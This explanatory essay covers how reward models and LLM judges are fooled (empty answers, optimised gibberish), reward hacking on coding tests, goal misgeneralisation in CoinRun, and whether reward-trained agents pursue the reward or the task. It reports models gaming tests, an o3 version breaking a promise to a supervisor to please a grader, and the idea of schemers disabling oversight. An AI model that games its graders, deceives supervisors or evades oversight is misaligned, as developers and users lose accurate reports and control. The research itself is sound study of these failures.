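When a task has a known correct answer, a language model can judge a new answer by checking whether it matches the correct one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges often accept answers with no content, even though checking for a match looks much easier than judging quality.

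They discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words of introduction, which the judge kept marking as correct. The team then tested ten responses of this kind, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on five sets of questions. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people about 500 ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

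| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, also trained to reject openings | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how it treats empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many empty answers.

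A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters had good agreement and fairly few false acceptances, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote reduced the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the largest model, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

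### High scores for gibberish

Meaningless text can fool a reward model much as a fooling image fools a classifier. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless strings that a reward model scores highly, using only the reward model's scores to guide the search. One target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer.

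That reward model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. Two versions of the attack produced gibberish that averaged 33.6 and 43.8 and outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 97.6% and 100% of the time, respectively. Against another reward model, the rates were 97.9% and 92.9%.

Random gibberish scored poorly with the top-ranked reward model, averaging −3.4 and never beating GPT-5. The reward model did better here than the digit classifier, which labelled almost any noise as a digit. The reward model's mistakes become common only when something searches for them.

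Ordinary training is a weaker search than this one, which had no penalty for moving away from natural language. A developer would also notice a chatbot that answered in gibberish. Mimics that still read like normal answers are more likely to survive in practice, and reward models accept many of them. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and one designed to exploit the model's weaknesses. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When the other answer had its expressions of uncertainty removed, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

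### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

The empty answers first appeared in training against Qwen2.5-72B, but judges from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted them, at rates that varied by judge and subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 28.2% of them on competition mathematics and 4.7% on school arithmetic, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% and 17.6% respectively.

Mimics found by search can be much more specific. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to find bad answers that three leading reward models would score highly. Human judges confirmed that the attack had succeeded in 79% to 100% of a sample. Each reward model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to text without punctuation. The answers transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another.

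However, the search partly ensured this result. It maximised

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second one and λ is usually above 1. An answer that both models liked would do badly. Nakkiran's search for perturbations that fool only one image classifier used the same idea. Both show that quirks of a single network exist, but not how large a share of mistakes they cause.

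A mimic can be even narrower, working only on the cases it was optimised for. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The researchers optimised short, meaningless additions on eight problems and tested them on eight new ones. For one reward model, the additions raised the scores on the original problems but not on the new ones, so they exploited how that model judged those particular solutions.

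### Training better judges

Zhao and colleagues made 20,000 extra training examples by cutting solutions off after the first sentence and labelling them wrong. A judge trained on these and 160,000 ordinary graded answers accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, though none had appeared in its training data. Most of the improvement over the original model came from the ordinary graded answers, as the table shows, and the extra examples mainly helped with the worst cases.

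Bukharin and colleagues added the bad answers their search found to the comparisons as rejected answers, then retrained the reward model. About 1,000 examples worked best, and adding many more made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded. Language models could then train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. The process used about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

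As with adversarial training on pictures, a judge that resists one search may still fail against another.

Researchers can also look for mimics while the language model is training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) used a second network, the auditor, to detect outputs that exploit the reward. With an auditor trained on three kinds of exploitation, flattery of the user fell from 72.4% to 39.2%, gaming of coding tasks from 61.3% to 21.4%, and the average answer shrank from 347 tokens (words or parts of words) to 165. An auditor trained only on flattery was fairly good at detecting padded answers but much worse at detecting gamed code.

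### Passing the tests without doing the task

In programming tasks, the reward often depends on passing a set of tests. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and ten tests each supply a list and check the result. A program that stores the ten correct results passes every test but can't sort an eleventh list. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, or cheating.

Current agents differ greatly in how often they do this. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker on 1 December that measures how often models exploit weaknesses in a task's objective or scoring instead of completing it. According to its launch statement, the lowest rates belong to five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates over 25 scenarios:

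| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October 2026. That was the lowest rate, and the next lowest was 39%. Grok cheated 78% of the time, and Gemini and DeepSeek 75%. Rates differed widely between developers on both benchmarks, but they also depend on the tasks, so neither benchmark gives a rate that would hold for every kind of work.

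It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reported in 2022 that more capable agents typically got higher proxy rewards and lower true ones, sometimes with a sudden change at a certain level of ability. Rogero finds mixed results for recent models. Two comparisons of coding agents found that the more capable ones cheated more, except for one developer's models in each, and a third found that they cheated less. Some models that don't cheat on standard tasks cheat on harder versions.

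Measuring cheating requires another judge, which can also make mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to read agents' reasoning and actions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every case of successful cheating they reported, but they also warn that they may have missed others.

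A correct output can still imitate success. The company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of real programming problems. According to Rogero, the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If the intended class is correct code, a retrieved solution belongs to it, and the tests correctly accepted it. But the evaluators wanted to know what Claude could solve by itself, and a retrieved solution only imitates evidence of that.

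### Marks of good work, or quirks of the judge?

The most disputed image mimics contained a pattern that helped the network label real photographs, while adversarial bugs relied on an accidental property of one network. Outputs that fool a judge also include both kinds.

If people tend to prefer fuller answers, length is a real sign of good work. Learning to rely on length makes a reward model more accurate in training, but it also makes the model overrate padded answers. People can easily see length, unlike the panda texture, and they can still disagree with the reward model's score because they also notice that the extra paragraphs add no information.

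The optimised gibberish looks more like a quirk. Random strings don't have the same effect, and the high scores can depend on including the whole string. In one attack, the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. It is hard to think of a mark of good writing that would appear only in the last eighth of a meaningless text.

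The empty answers are harder to classify, and judges may wrongly accept them for different reasons. On one set of general questions, GPT-4o accepted three English opening phrases 22% to 29% of the time, but a full stop or a comma less than 2% of the time. Real solutions often begin with such phrases, so GPT-4o may have treated them as a sign of a solution. LLaMA3-70B accepted punctuation and blank space at least as often as the phrases, which suggests that it wasn't responding to any feature of a good answer.

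There is further evidence that judges don't need this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two thirds of empty answers, graded the 160,000 ordinary answers used to train the smaller judge. The smaller judge agreed with people slightly better than Qwen2.5-72B did, but accepted only 1.1% of empty answers. This is what one would expect if Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers was a side effect and not part of how it recognised correct ones.

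On a theory based on training history, it is therefore disputed whether a padded answer is an error, as it is for the gibbon with the texture. Optimised gibberish is a clearer error, because responding to it never helped the reward model predict what people preferred. Both are errors if the developers' intentions set the standard.

Hand-written software tests have no training history of this kind. The ten tests for the sorting program run exactly as their author wrote them, and they accept the program with the stored results because it returns the right ten lists. We can call that a false acceptance only because the author wanted a program that sorts.

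## Is a reward-trained agent for the reward or for the task?

If a language model learns to pad its answers because a reward model scores long answers highly, it does well by the measure used to train it but doesn't give the good answers its developers wanted. To judge such a system, we need to separate what training selected it for, what it now pursues, and what people built it for. Here, a system pursues an outcome if it reliably reaches that outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles, whether or not anything inside it represents the outcome as a goal.

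### Functions and goals

Butlin argues that training on labels gives a system only functions, while training by reward can also give it goals. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency. Suppose a bird finds that red pellets taste good. Some state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking because the state occurs with the pellets. On Dretske's theory, the bird then acts on a thought about red pellets.

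AlexNet's response to pandas, described earlier, also meets Dretske's conditions. Butlin thinks it is wrong to call AlexNet an agent, so he concludes that the conditions are too weak. Performing a function is not enough to make AlexNet an agent, since a heart also performs one.

AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later. It can't behave this way because its answers don't affect which picture comes next. Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. DQN's training doesn't specify the correct move, and each move affects which screens come next.

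DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each move, training adjusts this estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a game gives 10 points for opening a door, which ends the round, and nothing for picking up the key. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the difference. The first time the network opens the door, the difference is 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The network learns to pick up the key because doing so leads to opening the door, even though the key itself earns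 no points.

On Butlin's "instrumental view", an agent is a system that selects some of its outputs through a process that includes learning. The process must use information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and serve to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. A robot programmed to cross one particular maze is not an agent, because it learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent either, because pulling a lever doesn't change the program's situation.

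A model trained by reward on long programming tasks is plausibly an agent, because each command it runs changes what it reads next. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't one, because its predictions in training don't affect the text that follows.

Butlin uses "goal" to mean a standard for the whole system, by which its actions succeed if they contribute to greater reward over an episode. He says he isn't trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act from a goal instead of a habit. A system could therefore have a goal in this sense and pursue something else.

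### The copy that isn't an agent

Suppose someone records every screen DQN receives and the move it makes, then trains another network to predict the moves from the screens. The copy also picks up the key and opens the door. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent. The key's value explains why picking it up is in the training data, but the copy's training never used information about what any move led to.

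The obvious objection is that a system and a copy that behaves the same way can get different verdicts on whether they are agents. Anyone who has to predict or stop the copy can ignore this difference. Butlin accepts the consequence, and he also thinks that Swampman would not be an agent at first. He considers basing agency on what happens just before an action, such as reasoning about what to do. But this would make it hard to distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it answers. It would also hide the fact that DQN, like systems that plan ahead, acts as it does because of what its actions lead to.

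This is a fair defence of using a system's history to decide what its goal is, but it doesn't show that the two systems pursue different things. If the copy reaches the door from any starting point, it pursues the door as much as DQN does. Their histories may still help us predict what each will do on screens unlike those in the recordings.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when an agent pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. A program generates endless different levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

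The agent learned to reach the coin. When the team put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent can run into a coin by accident, and the trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

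The agent still got past the obstacles, so it had not become incompetent. To distinguish incompetence from pursuit of a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability that a system aiming at some goal would take a given path with the probability that an unoptimised system would. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

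Shah, Varma and colleagues add in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. If the agent couldn't reach the moved coin, it would be failing for lack of ability. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training. CoinRun differs from the padded answers, which are a case of misspecification, because its reward was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats misspecification as a separate problem.

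### Coin, wall or "move right"?

At least three goals would have earned full reward on every training level. They predict different behaviour in two tests:

| Goal | The coin is somewhere else | The agent can pass through the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Goes to the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Keeps going through the wall |

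The agent reached the passable wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour best.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. When the researchers tested the critic on 950 images, it predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing a coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the passable wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running. Although all the reward had come from the coin, the actor and the critic had each learned a different stand-in for it.

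*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both under all the training conditions. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue the unintended goal elsewhere. The result doesn't imply that this will happen, because other features of the network and its training influence which goal the network learns.

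These influences are hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find particular objects in mazes, then trained some of them to find a second object. Those agents often kept valuing a feature they had valued in the first stage, even when the second object lacked it.

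Brown and Young also tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training had never rewarded them for choosing consistently between such objects. An agent's consistent pursuit of something is therefore weak evidence that training selected for it.

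### What happens when training varies?

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, and more variation reduced it further. An agent that ran to the end of those levels would miss the reward, so training favoured going to the coin. Those levels are like training pictures that have the panda texture but no panda.

A little variation in training doesn't always change what an agent learns to pursue. In one maze, a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers let its position vary within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that gained 1 point for each apple, lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields that protected it but gave no points. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters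 were nearly always around. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. It had eaten apples in training, so it had the information it needed, but preferring shields had barely lowered its score. Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost the same as those trained on 200.

Makers can also have a program search for levels that distinguish the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains the agent on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. A level where the agent runs past a coin has high regret, so such levels appear more often. The method helped to reduce goal misgeneralisation. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward works less well, because some levels offer little reward to any agent.

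An agent can come to pursue a useful means for its own sake, even when the reward is unambiguous. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest required one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

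Language models show a similar attraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving around a grid always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door. But a key that served no purpose also influenced its path. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction came from the model's earlier training on text, not from any reward in the grid.

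### Does training by reward produce agents that seek reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by reward are not necessarily for getting reward, even though training keeps whatever gets more of it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

He points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced people who care about food and friends and often don't care how many descendants they have.

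Turner also argues that reward is a number the training procedure uses to change the network, and that the network need not represent it at all. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, this gives it no reason to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons, and then less rubbish would end up in the bin.

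Some learning methods have been proven to end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume the agent tries everything often enough. A person who learned this way would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug, but real people and robots don't explore that thoroughly.

An agent that Shah and colleagues tested fits his view well. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, even though it could observe its past reward.

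Turner limits the argument to a family of methods that includes the one used for CoinRun. He thinks intelligent agents may come to value reward to some degree, but not as their main motive. His original essay claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He later corrected this because it isn't true of these methods in general. He now holds that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

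The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the main reply in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, "do whatever I expect to be rewarded" will earn more reward than "do the task" wherever the two differ, so training should gradually favour it. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, answered that an agent that already cares about the task might avoid trying the actions that would change what it cares about. But he claimed only that such agents won't necessarily seek reward.

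Lukas Finnveden added that this defence is weaker when reward and task differ slightly all the time, as they do with human feedback. An agent can avoid a reward button, but not every case in which a slightly longer answer scores better. The CoinRun agent doesn't settle this dispute, because nothing suggests that it could represent the process that rewarded it.

### Several motivations that fit the same training

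Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a model that doesn't assume either answer. Their behavioural selection model asks which patterns of thought would, through the actions they cause in training, gain influence over what the system does once people are using it. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds:

- **Fitness-seekers** aim at reward, or at something close to it such as having influence after training.
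- **Schemers** have some other long-term aim and earn reward because this helps them keep power to pursue it.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test results into a program.

At their best, a kludge, a reward-seeker and a schemer all behave the same way in training. If cheating on a test earns more reward, all three cheat. They differ later, when new options appear. A kludge has learned a few tricks, or just "move right" in the very simple case of the CoinRun agent, and probably won't invent a very different plan. A reward-seeker might, and a schemer might disable its oversight.

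Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the case for expecting reward-seeking depends on it being a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about distant aims. Several similar goals, such as having influence after training, also have these advantages.

One reply to the model is that a motivation can fit the selection and still be unlikely, because the training procedure also has to find it. A general aim may be no easier to learn than a set of tricks if the system must learn the tricks anyway. The 2026 and earlier maze results likewise show that network design and the order of training affect which goal an agent acquires. The clarifying post also concedes that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them, which could be the most important influence.

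### Testing what language models follow

A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Their main test of honesty went like this:

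1. Train one copy of a model on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. Train another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.
3. Give both copies a programming task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let them finish.
4. Compare how often they break the promise.

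The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. For a late version, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader therefore grew as reward training continued.

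They found the same trend with style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. In tests that left out the grader and set the leadership, users and a fictional EU law against each other, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests also followed the grader more. On one style choice, the difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but for another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

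This is good evidence that training by reward can make a language model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader wants. A kludge that ignored such beliefs would not respond in this way. The evidence doesn't refute Turner, who said that he had not yet analysed agents that start out as language models. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from a schemer that seeks it for another purpose. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the extra training on the documents might have changed the models in other ways.

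Language models can miss the intended goal without reasoning about graders. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested them in text versions of small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Leading models often earned the visible reward but failed on the hidden score. Training smaller models by reward didn't correct this, because they quickly found a strategy that earned reward and stopped exploring before they found the safe one. In one grid world, models did well on the hidden score only because they had misunderstood the situation.

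Developers can try to train the intended goal directly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for solving programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They evaluated it on other tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating.

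Without the constitution, the model's rate of cheating on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the team kept rewarding them for following it. But on short writing tasks, which were unlike the programming ones, they still cheated less than the original model. The earlier training evidently still affected their behavior in situations that the later rewards didn't cover.

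### Judging an agent that reaches a stand-in

The CoinRun agent described earlier runs past a coin to the end of a level. In training, running right led it to the coin, the coin produced 10 points, and the points led the procedure to strengthen the settings that produced the run. All of these steps helped cause the selection, so the indeterminacy problem arises again. Under Millikan's principle, running right helped only because a coin was there, so the agent has failed under conditions that aren't Normal. The coin made no difference to the agent's response, so if we extend Neander's principle from signals to actions, the agent was selected for responding to the layout of the level and has succeeded.

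The agent's history fits "for the reward" and "for the task" equally well because reward and coin always came together in training. Reward and task did separate for the model that learned to pad its answers. Training kept the padding because it scored well, even when it didn't improve the answers, so that model was selected for the score. The same is true of the programs that learned to cheat on tests. The more often reward and task diverge during training, the stronger the case that training selected for reward. But a system selected for reward may not pursue it, since a kludge can get reward by habit.

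| System | Selected for | Pursues | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Disputed: getting the coin, or running to where it always was | Moving right | Getting the coin |
| Keys-and-chests agent | Opening chests, with collecting keys as a means | Mostly keys | Opening chests |
| Model that pads its answers | High scores from the reward model | Unclear: length, apparent quality or the score itself | Good answers |
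| Late version of o3 | High scores from graders | Often whatever it believes the grader rewards | Doing what its developers and users want |

On Butlin's account, the CoinRun agent has the goal of getting more reward, because its training was sensitive to how its moves led to reward. By that standard, it fails whenever it misses the coin, even if it never pursued reward in the other sense.

If intentions set the standard, every system in the table fails when it reaches only the stand-in, whatever its training favoured. But intentions can differ too. The original maze game places the cheese at random, but Langosco and colleagues kept it in the upper right corner during training to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The agent failed to find the cheese, but it worked as the demonstration they intended.
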